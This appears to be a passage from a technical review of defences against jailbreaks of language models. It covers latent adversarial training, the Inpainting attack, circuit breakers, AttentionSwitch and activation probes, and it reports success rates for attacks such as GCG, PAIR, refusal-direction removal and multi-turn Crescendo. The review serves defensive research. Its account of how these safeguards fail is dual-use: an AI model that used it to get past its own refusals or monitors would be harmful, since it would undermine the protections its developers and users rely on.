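Latent training also changes how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and measured how much of the difference lay along a few directions. In the ordinary chat model, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 5%. After latent training, the figures were 54% and 20%, so refusal had become concentrated in two directions.

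The team then removed each model's main refusal direction from its activations, an attack that requires access to the weights, and sent each model 520 harmful requests. The model with latent training refused 16.9% of the requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary model and 38.1% for one trained with perturbed embeddings. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but the embedding-trained model was clearly more robust. Latent training did help somewhat when the team removed a direction calculated from another model, so a developer who tested only directions from other models would have missed the weakness. The experiment covered one model and used the version of latent training by Casper and colleagues, so the targeted version may behave differently.

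### An attack from November 2025

The strongest recent evidence comes from Inpainting, an attack that appeared after several of these defences. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write natural-sounding prompts that would plausibly precede a harmful answer. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested Inpainting and four other attacks on models with different kinds of adversarial training.

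The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, scored by the StrongREJECT judge. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a prompt. The sixth column gives the share of requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the model's compliance rate on XSTest, a set of requests used to detect needless refusals.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Compliance |
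|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| GCG plus perturbed embeddings (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Inpainting prompts plus perturbed embeddings (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

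The latent model was not trained on GCG, PAIR or Best-of-N, and these attacks succeeded against it 8% of the time on average. That average was a poor predictor of the model's resistance to Inpainting, a later attack, which succeeded 94% of the time. Against circuit breakers, Inpainting succeeded 92% of the time.

Hu and colleagues explain the failure by separating two sources of error in adversarial training. Training may fail to find the worst small change to each prompt, a problem earlier methods had largely dealt with, or the training prompts may cover too little of natural language. Their method, DAT, addresses the second problem by generating new prompts with the diffusion model and then perturbing each prompt's embeddings.

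They also prove that the risk over natural language differs from the risk over generated prompts by at most 2Mε. Here M is an upper bound on the size of the loss, and ε is an upper bound on how far, on average, the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a given harmful answer is from the true one in total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, for example, the two risks are within 0.1 of each other.

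The bound applies only to an average, and nobody knows ε for real language. An attacker can also choose prompts so rare in ordinary text that they contribute almost nothing to that average. DAT relies on the embedding perturbations to cover some of these prompts. The table shows that a model trained only on Inpainting prompts, without the perturbations, resisted Inpainting but remained almost defenceless against Best-of-N.

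DAT's training included 1,600 prompts made with Inpainting, so its 32% against Inpainting is not a result on an unseen attack. Only the harmful requests in the test were new. The result shows that a developer can add protection against a newly discovered attack without losing most of the existing protection, but how DAT would do against the next new attack is unknown.

The pattern was similar on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Inpainting succeeded on 92% of requests after training with perturbed embeddings, 75% after MixAT and 14% after DAT. Increasing model size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and finds that size does not predict robustness. Mazeika and colleagues had found the same within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Neither comparison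 is about adversarial training on large models, so such training could still generalise better there.

### Training on techniques instead of whole attacks

If most new jailbreaks recombine a small number of old techniques, a defence that detects those techniques should also detect many attacks that don't exist yet. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* develops this idea by deriving 21 "meta-operations" from 13 known jailbreak methods. Examples include replacing words, translating text and nesting a request inside a scenario. These operations can form 210 pairs and 1,330 sets of three, so learning them takes far less work than collecting an example of every combination.

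The model first learns from worked examples to examine a prompt, name the operations that disguise the real request and infer that request. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct and consistent reasoning, with a bonus for proposing operations that are not on the list.

The study tests three attacks whose operations the training covers and four whose operations it does not. On Qwen2.5-7B and the JailbreakBench set of requests, with GPT-4o as judge, the three seen attacks succeeded at most 1.03% of the time. The four unseen attacks succeeded between 2.45% and 6.32% of the time, compared with 88% to 94% on the undefended model. Against R2D, another defence based on reasoning, the same four succeeded between 18% and 38% of the time. The new defence's refusal rate on a test of excessive caution fell from 15.14% to 8.15%, so it did not achieve its results by refusing more.

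These are good results, but they don't directly support the recombination view. That view predicts success against new combinations of known operations, whereas the four unseen attacks use operations outside the list. After the first training stage, which taught the model only the listed operations, the unseen attacks still succeeded between 12.87% and 32.73% of the time, while two of the seen attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Much of the protection against unseen attacks therefore came from reinforcement learning, which encouraged the model to consider operations outside the list. The four attacks were also withheld from training, not invented after it.

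In a further experiment, the researchers took the training operations from two or three of five attacks and tested the model on the rest. Operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which nest requests in scenarios or map them onto other content, generalised well, while those from PAIR and FlipAttack generalised less well. The researchers suggest that the first two share an underlying structure with one of the attacks left out of training, which embeds a request in a function call. FlipAttack, by contrast, works mainly by disturbing the text itself. If they are right, training on a list of techniques protects against new attacks that resemble something on the list, and its value depends on how well the developers guessed which techniques would matter.

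Training a model against a technique does help once someone has found it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse requests reworded in the way that had defeated R2D2, then tested it on different harmful requests. When these examples made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. Each such patch makes the model less helpful, which limits how many a developer can add.

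Their results on OpenAI's newer GPT-4o suggest that patching a model against a well-known attack can leave it open to a simpler one. GCG suffixes made for another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The simple rewording still succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, as scored by the same judge.

### Which attacks make useful training data

A developer with limited resources might train on whichever attacks succeed most often. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, find that this can be a poor guide. They rate an attack by how much it improves a defence and call the improved system's score v(S), where S is the set of attacks used to build it. The value of attack i is then its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group:

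φ(i) = average over all orderings of [ v(attacks before i, plus i) − v(attacks before i) ]

Suppose two attacks each raise the score by 0.5 alone but by only 0.6 together, because they expose much the same weakness. Each adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so each has a value of 0.3. A developer who already has one would gain only 0.1 from the other.

In one experiment, researchers defended Llama-3-8B with examples from one type of attack at a time, and compared ten types. An attack's success rate against the undefended model barely predicted how useful its examples were for defence, with a rank correlation of 0.215, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Optimised suffixes had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh in usefulness, while role-play ranked second despite never succeeding against the undefended model.

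The difference in usefulness was smaller than the rankings suggest, with defence scores of 0.890 for role-play and 0.846 for optimised suffixes. More importantly, the experiment used in-context defence, which puts the examples in the model's prompt instead of changing its weights. Role-play examples may be useful there because a model can easily infer a general rule from readable text, and that advantage might not carry over to training.

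Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training in another experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B, but their aim was to predict the score of a combination of attacks without testing it. After observing 150 combinations, their predictor explained 83% of the variation in the scores of other combinations. This reduces the work of finding a good combination, although a developer would still have to build and test many defended models first.

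In a third experiment, which again used in-context defence, the results depended heavily on which attacks were combined. Each combination was scored from 0 to 1, with 80% of the weight on robustness and 20% on avoiding needless refusals. Combining the two most successful attacks gave a score of 0.572, while the pair selected by the team's search scored 0.854. Adding more attacks did not reliably help. Randomly chosen sets of four averaged 0.534, compared with 0.618 for random pairs, though each average covers only five sets. The scores do not separate protection against the chosen attacks from protection against others, so the combination with the highest score may not be the best preparation for new attacks.

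Success rates may be more useful for choosing examples within one attack method. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 Inpainting prompts for each harmful request, then trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. When the two models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of Inpainting attacks and the second 39%. Even a model trained on a single effective prompt per request resisted 46%. The two studies are compatible, since a model may learn little about a method from prompts that fail, and little about other methods from a method that often succeeds.

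How a defence uses its training examples may matter as much as which examples it has. *AttentionSwitch*, which rescales components of the model instead of retraining it to refuse, rejected 97.18% of attacks on average when trained only on GCG, the one attack R2D2 was also trained on. When trained only on hand-written jailbreaks, it rejected 98.32%, so its results barely changed with the type of attack it learned from. These averages may include the attack used in training, and they come from different tests than R2D2's, so the two defences are not directly comparable.

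## Circuit breakers and other defences that act on internal representations

An attacker can ask for the same harmful recipe in many ways, but the model has to produce the recipe each time. Circuit breakers are therefore designed to disrupt the activations that a model computes while it writes a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. If those activations are much the same under every attack, the defence should also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet. The first results, from 2024, seemed to support this, but later attacks defeated the defence.

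### Reading and controlling representations

Circuit breakers come from representation engineering, which *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents as a way to understand and control a model through patterns of activation instead of individual neurons. Researchers look for the pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as truthfulness (representation reading), and alter it to change what the model does (representation control).

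The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers usually find a pattern by giving the model contrasting pairs of inputs and comparing the activations. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference, (4, 0), is a direction associated with harmfulness. Researchers can measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along this direction. They can also use it as a steering vector, adding or subtracting a multiple of it while the model runs. Real models have far more activations. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 per layer for each token (a short piece of text).

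When Zou and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B's activations along a direction of this kind, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 12.4% to 91.2%. Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this, but the result shows that a few directions can largely determine whether a model complies.

### How Representation Rerouting works

Representation Rerouting, the circuit-breaker method of Zou and colleagues, changes the model's activations permanently through training. It uses two sets of text.

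The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, written by a model without safety training. It does not have to include jailbreak prompts. If a model already refuses well, a harmful request makes it start refusing, and the harmful activations never appear. For such models, the team removed the requests and kept the answers, so that the model processes harmful text without first refusing.

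The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and the harmless requests from XSTest. Testing the model on XSTest therefore reuses its training data. For Llama-3, the retain set also includes examples of proper refusals.

Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw examples from both sets.
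2. Run the harmful examples through both models and compute the rerouting loss, which is high when their activations point in similar directions.
3. Run the retain examples through both models and compute the retain loss, which is high when their activations differ.
4. Add the two losses, each with its own weight, and update the model to reduce the total.

If o stands for the original model's activations and n for the new model's, the losses are:

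rerouting loss = max(0, cos(o, n))

retain loss = ‖o − n‖

The cosine, cos(o, n), is 1 when the lists of numbers o and n point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The rerouting loss is the maximum of zero and this cosine, an operation known as ReLU. For example, let o be (3, 4). If n is also (3, 4), the loss is 1. If n is (4, −3), the loss is 0. If n is (−3, −4), the cosine is −1 but the loss is still 0, so pushing the activations past perpendicular does not reduce the loss further.

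The cosine ignores length, so (40, −30) would also give a loss of 0. The retain loss depends on length because harmless text should produce exactly the same activations as before.

The weights change during training. At step t of T, they are:

weight on rerouting = α × (1 − t/2T)

weight on retaining = α × t/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on disrupting harmful activations fell from almost 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on preserving normal activations rose from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU, a small fraction of what R2D2's adversarial training needed.

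Zou and colleagues tried other targets for the harmful activations. On Llama-3, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average when the activations were pushed towards random directions, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, random targets gave lower attack success than the cosine loss but also made the model less capable.

A model with circuit breakers often produces meaningless text when it starts to give a harmful answer. In one test, the team supplied the opening of a harmful answer and compared the activations of Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers. The activations diverged from layer 10 onwards before the model had written anything itself. In a similar test on Mistral-7B with a key word disguised, they diverged only after the model had begun to write. A circuit breaker can therefore act after a disguised prompt has got past the model's initial refusal, whereas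 an input classifier must flag the prompt before the answer starts.

### The argument that the attack should not matter

Zou and colleagues argue that the representation a model uses to generate harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicits it. If so, developers would need to collect examples of harmful output, which they can describe in advance, rather than every prompt that might produce it. They also note that a model generates an answer in many steps and an attacker has to keep control throughout, so the defence has many chances to interrupt.

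The independence cannot be literal, because a model's activations depend on everything it has read, including the attack. The argument works only if the activations behind a harmful answer are similar enough across attacks that training on some attacks also changes the activations under the rest.

The argument also requires output that is recognisably harmful. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, but a prompt injection may call for an ordinary action. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to content that a model should never produce. They also tested a version for agents, models that act by calling software functions. When they forced the model to begin its response with a function call, the defence cut compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%. But the requests came from users, not injections, and the researchers had added harmful function calls to the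 training data.

### The results from 2024

When Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers, the average success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. R2D2 averaged 31.7% on the same tests. The table groups the attacks by origin and gives each group's average success rate before and after the change.

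| Test | Mistral-7B: before, after | Llama-3-8B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8%, 4.9% | 12.4%, 1.2% |
| Five attacks from HarmBench | 83.0%, 11.8% | 18.5%, 2.4% |
| Four other attacks | 73.7%, 8.5% | 69.0%, 6.3% |
| All ten | 76.7%, 9.8% | 38.1%, 3.8% |

The HarmBench attacks are GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, TAP-Transfer and hand-written jailbreaks. The other four are translation, prefilling, direct changes to the model's embeddings, and direct changes to its activations. Prefilling and the two direct attacks need more control than a typical chat user has, and they account for about two-thirds of Llama-3's original average. The improvement against ordinary text prompts was therefore smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the headline figures.

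PAIR remained the most successful attack on the protected Mistral-7B, at 23.3%, but this was well under half its success rate against R2D2. R2D2 still resisted GCG, the attack it was trained on, and translated requests slightly better.

General ability barely changed. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, went from 8.05 to 8.00. It refused 6.2% of real users' harmless prompts, up from 2.2%.

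The team also trained probes on the same two sets of text. These left the model unchanged but stopped an answer as soon as any part of it looked harmful. Over five tests on Llama-3, attacks succeeded on average 32.6% of the time without a defence, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with rerouting, at similar rates of needless refusal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking the answer throughout, which both defences do. But the comparison favours the probes, because no attacker optimised prompts against them.

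### How unseen the test attacks were

The developers used attacks to design the defence, although no attack in the test supplied training prompts. They chose its hyperparameters, settings such as α that are not learned during training, by testing candidates on fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Five of the nine attacks in the final test also come from HarmBench, so these five were probably used in development.

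Tuning a few settings cannot make a defence memorise individual prompts, but it can favour a version that happens to work against particular attack families. If this had mattered much, circuit breakers should have done better against the HarmBench attacks than against the other four. Instead, average success on Llama-3 fell by 87% for the HarmBench attacks and 91% for the others, and on Mistral-7B by 86% and 88%. This check is rough because the groups contain different kinds of attack, but it gives no sign that tuning inflated the results.

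Prefilling attacks may have resembled the training examples more than they seem to. With the requests removed, those examples place the model partway through a harmful answer that it did not begin, much as a prefilling attack does. In an experiment on this choice with Llama-3, adding examples that bypass refusal reduced average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5% over six tests, one of which was prefilling.

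Including refusals in the retain set made the model less robust. Without them, average attack success was only 0.6%, but the model became less capable. The developers accepted some extra risk to keep the model useful, so the method can achieve lower attack success rates than those reported for the final version.

The harmful requests were not entirely new either. The developers removed training examples whose wording closely matched HarmBench's standard requests, but this filter would miss paraphrases. They also divided the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. The models based on Llama-3 protected best against the kind of harm they had trained on. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for the Mistral-7B models.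 A circuit breaker may therefore need examples of the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, even if it needs no knowledge of the attack.

### A multi-turn attack that changes the representation

Multi-turn attacks test more directly whether a harmful answer has the same representation however the attacker obtains it. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful request through a series of seemingly harmless questions. They ran up to 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful aims. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama-3-8B and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers.

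The automatic judge's verdicts did not always match the team's own definition of success, so the team carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the activations in detail. They first trained probes on the circuit-breaker and retain sets to distinguish activations of harmful answers from those of harmless ones. The probe for the protected model was 99.9% accurate on held-out data. However, the data consisted of individual pieces of text, so parts of the same answer may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

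They then gave the model the final harmful answer from each attack and varied only what came before it. The probe classified much more of the answer as harmful when it followed a direct harmful request than when it followed the whole conversation. The more of the conversation they included, the less harmful the same words generally appeared. By the end, the activations in both the original and protected models were closer to those of harmless text than to those of harmful text.

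Putting all the earlier messages into a single prompt gave almost identical results. Hiding the model's own earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some cases but had little effect in others. The activations seem to change because of the harmless-looking context, which a single prompt can also contain.

This is evidence against at least the strong form of the independence claim, because the model represented identical output differently. The activations may still have contained some trace of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have learned some other difference between the training examples and the conversations. They also looked closely at only five conversations, all from one attack. A circuit breaker trained on multi-turn examples might recognise a pattern that this probe missed.

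Zou and colleagues said they focused on single-turn conversations, so they did not claim protection against Crescendo, a multi-turn attack. But nothing in their argument for why the defence should generalise limits it to single-turn conversations.

### Later attacks and the replies to them

Later evaluations reached 100% success against circuit-breaker models, both by changing the embeddings directly and with ordinary text prompts.

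An attacker who changes embeddings feeds the model numbers that need not correspond to any text, which requires running the model oneself. The embedding result is therefore little guide to what a chatbot's users could do. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong threat for language models, but their own test included such an attack, which succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral-7B. The later evaluation reached 100% success with a few changes to the attack, so the low figures reflected a weak search as well as a strong defence.

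The result with text is more serious because the attack needs no access to embeddings. Nasr and colleagues obtained it on HarmBench's requests, using an attacking model that learned from its successes and failures. They describe circuit breakers as trained on existing attacks, but the training set consists of harmful answers, so a narrow collection of attack prompts cannot fully explain the failure. The Inpainting attack, which also uses ordinary text, usually succeeded against circuit breakers too.

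*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a short outside check, found some weaknesses within days of the code's release in 2024. It notes that the optimised attacks in the original test all tried to make the model begin its answer in a particular way. It reports that the model was moderately vulnerable when the attack aimed for a different kind of opening, and highly vulnerable to an attack guided by the model's activations. The original test covered several attack methods, but they may all have aimed for the same kind of opening.

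Readers of the post objected that the attack in the experiment with different openings was tuned and tested on the same single request. They argued that a defence is still valuable if it makes attackers work several times harder. Those defending the post answered that one success is informative when the question is about the worst case, and that finding an opening that worked took only four tries. Both points are reasonable, because a single success shows that protection is incomplete but does not measure how much effort the defence adds.

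The same check found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller increase, but on real users' conversations, most of which probably don't involve sensitive subjects. A doctor or security researcher might notice the change more than the average user would.

### AttentionSwitch and other recent defences

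Newer defences intervene in smaller parts of the model, often without changing its weights. Jailbreak Antidote (2025) adjusts some activations along a direction associated with safety. AdaSteer (2025) varies the strength of its steering depending on the prompt. ASGuard (2026) rescales parts of selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the text. It also fine-tunes the model. DDPO (2026) inserts a learned defensive signal at one layer.

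*AttentionSwitch* learns which attention heads to change and how much to change them at the same time. By default it selects 20% of the heads and leaves the rest alone. For each piece of text in the prompt, it computes a score from a selected head's own activations and multiplies the head's output by:

factor = 5^tanh(score)

The function tanh keeps the exponent between −1 and 1, so the factor is between 0.2 and 5. A score of 0 gives a factor of 1, which changes nothing, and a score of 0.5 gives about 2.1. Training adjusts the scores so that the model gives its usual refusal to harmful prompts and its usual answer to harmless ones.

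AttentionSwitch acts only while the model reads the prompt, so it relies on signs of harm there, whereas circuit breakers can also respond to harm that becomes apparent in the answer. AttentionSwitch's changes still influence the answer through what the model stored while reading the prompt.

Trained on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, AttentionSwitch rejected more than 96% of harmful prompts on average across five models. It did so whether the harmful examples were all plain requests or an equal mixture of plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. This is probably because the models can already recognise and refuse harmful goals, and AttentionSwitch mainly strengthens that ability. That would be encouraging for defence against later attacks, since a defence trained without jailbreaks cannot have overfitted to them.

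But the average depends on the choice of attacks. One of the test's nine categories consists of plain harmful requests, and six consist of strings found by automated searches, which generally leave the request visible. The other two, hand-written jailbreaks and PAIR, disguise it more thoroughly. The undefended models rejected about 71% of the test prompts, so many of the attacks were weak. The test also included no translation, ciphers or multi-turn conversations.

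The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. DeepSeek-7B rejected 93.19% of hand-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but only 72.77% after training on the mixture, which included some hand-written jailbreaks. With so few training examples, the choice of examples may matter more than the number of families they represent.

These results all come from fixed prompts, but the study also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models after training them on plain requests alone. The average rejection rate across the two attacks was 85.23% with the study's own defence, compared with 79.45% for DDPO, 65.70% for ASGuard and about 59% with no defence. The table shows rejection rates for PAIR, the more successful attack.

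| Model | No defence | AttentionSwitch, fixed PAIR prompts | AttentionSwitch, PAIR adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.49% | 98.30% | 78.30% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 37.87% | 84.68% | 72.34% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 30.21% | 89.36% | 75.32% |
| Vicuna-13B | 47.23% | 99.15% | 92.34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.87% | 97.45% | 89.36% |

PAIR's average success rate rose from 6% with fixed prompts to 18% when it could adapt to the defended model's replies. On Llama-3.1, the defence had seemed to stop nearly every PAIR attack, but once PAIR adapted, the model's rejection rate was only about seven percentage points higher than with no defence. The other four models kept most of the improvement.

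Both adaptive tests reran standard attack programs against the defended model. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that use only such attacks, because an attacker who understands a defence can design an attack specifically to defeat it. Nobody in this study tried to find prompts that exploit the way AttentionSwitch rescales attention heads, so a more determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these attacks did.

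## Input classifiers and probes tested on held-out attacks

Input classifiers leave the model unchanged, unlike circuit breakers and steering methods, which alter how it responds to an attack. Some classifiers take only minutes to train, so researchers can hold out each attack family or dataset in turn and test how well a classifier trained on the rest detects it. Detection ranges from near-perfect to almost none, and much depends on what the remaining training data has in common with the test data.

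### How a classifier learns to flag attacks

A text classifier works from the words of the prompt. Developers usually take a small pretrained language model, add an output that gives a single score, and train it on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one such classifier, has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smaller chat models it might protect.

A probe works from the activations of a large language model as it reads the prompt. Fomin trains one as follows:

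1. Run each labelled prompt through the language model and record the activations at one layer, at the last token of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives a list, h, of 4,096 numbers.
2. Give each number a weight. Multiply the numbers by their weights, add up the results and add a constant b.
3. Convert the total into a score between 0 and 1: score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
4. Adjust the weights and the constant until attacks score close to 1 and harmless prompts close to 0, with a penalty for large weights.

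Suppose a probe used only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A prompt with activations (2, 1) would have a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, and a prompt with activations (0, 1) would have a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first prompt.

A classifier trained to separate attacks from harmless prompts may learn any difference between the two groups. If all the harmless examples are office emails, it can do very well by recognising office emails. The risk of learning such a shortcut is greatest with datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, because the classifier can then infer the label by recognising the dataset.

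### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden text. Two datasets come from similar password-guessing games and count as one in the main tests, which leaves 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts.

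In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffled all the prompts together, divided them into five parts, and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. Every test prompt was new, but the training data included others from the same dataset. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained the probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth. The table gives the AUC for each test.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
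|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points, depending on the model, between performance on datasets included in training and on datasets left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, a random harmless prompt scores as more suspicious than a random attack about 1 time in 11 when the datasets are left out, up from 1 in 250 when they are included. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did no better on left-out datasets, with an AUC of 0.910.

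Part of the drop may come from combining scores from different probes. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and the overall AUC ranks all the scores together. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. An operator would face the same problem, though, because nobody can choose the best threshold for a source of prompts that has not appeared yet.

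Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a separate comparison for each. The table gives the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Contents | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
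| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gap ranges from about 1 to 25 points. A probe trained without the Enron emails falsely flagged 17.4% of them.

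A developer cannot tell from the type of attack how well a probe will detect it. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Detection also depends on the model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Even reading the activations a few tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt, raised detection of HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% and lowered detection of LLMail, a set of email injections, from 71.4% to 29.1%.

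Fomin also removed whole categories of training datasets. Removing both sets of harmful requests lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. Removing all the datasets devoted to jailbreaks made little further difference (70.8% to 69.8%), and neither did removing all those devoted to indirect injections (62.3% to 61.6%). Detection of LLMail improved by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were removed. Training on injections from one source apparently did little to help the probe detect injections from another. The jailbreak figure is weaker evidence, because mixed datasets such as Qualifire, which remained in the training data, also contain jailbreaks.

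On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, the weighted average gap was 12.5 points, larger than the overall figure, so datasets with only one kind of label do not account for the whole gap. The overall figure is lower partly because it includes easy harmless datasets, on which the probe does well whether or not it trained on them. Some harmless prompts also appear in more than one dataset, so leaving a dataset out of training did not always make its prompts new to the probe.

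### Whether the probe learns to recognise datasets

A model's activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from, which a probe could exploit. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using Llama-3.1-8B's raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers use it because single features are often easier to interpret than single activations.

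To find the features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compares each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after removing each dataset in turn:

retention of feature j = minimum over datasets i of [ weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets ]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2 after removing each of three datasets. Its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, because nearly all its weight came from one dataset. A feature with a retention near 1 keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is missing, and a negative retention means removing some dataset reverses the sign of the feature's weight.

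Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have passed a simple check for usefulness.

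A feature with low retention depends on a particular dataset, but it is not necessarily spurious. The dependence may reflect incidental formatting or an attack that no other dataset covers. For example, if only one dataset contained injections in tool output, a feature that correctly detected them would lose its weight when that dataset was removed.

Removing all 14 shortcuts only changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carry much the same information. Fomin therefore uses the shortcuts to diagnose what the probe relies on and does not claim that they cause the gap.

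An experiment on the raw activations gives somewhat more direct evidence. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identify the dataset and retrained the probe. Accuracy on datasets absent from training fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average. Some of what identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks, so a developer cannot remove all the dataset information without also losing some information about attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets, with detection of LLMail rising by 21.4 points and detection of InjecAgent falling by 34.4.

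That experiment was one of seven attempts to improve results on absent datasets with standard methods. The table gives the change in overall accuracy.

| Method | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Remove the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
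| Train the detector so that a second classifier cannot tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to closing gaps of 8 points or more. The +0.4 gain was also unstable, with large gains on one dataset and losses on another. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist. A more flexible detector, a small neural network trained on the same activations, did worse than the simple probe on datasets absent from training, with an AUC of 0.841 compared with 0.912.

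### Ready-made guardrails on the same datasets

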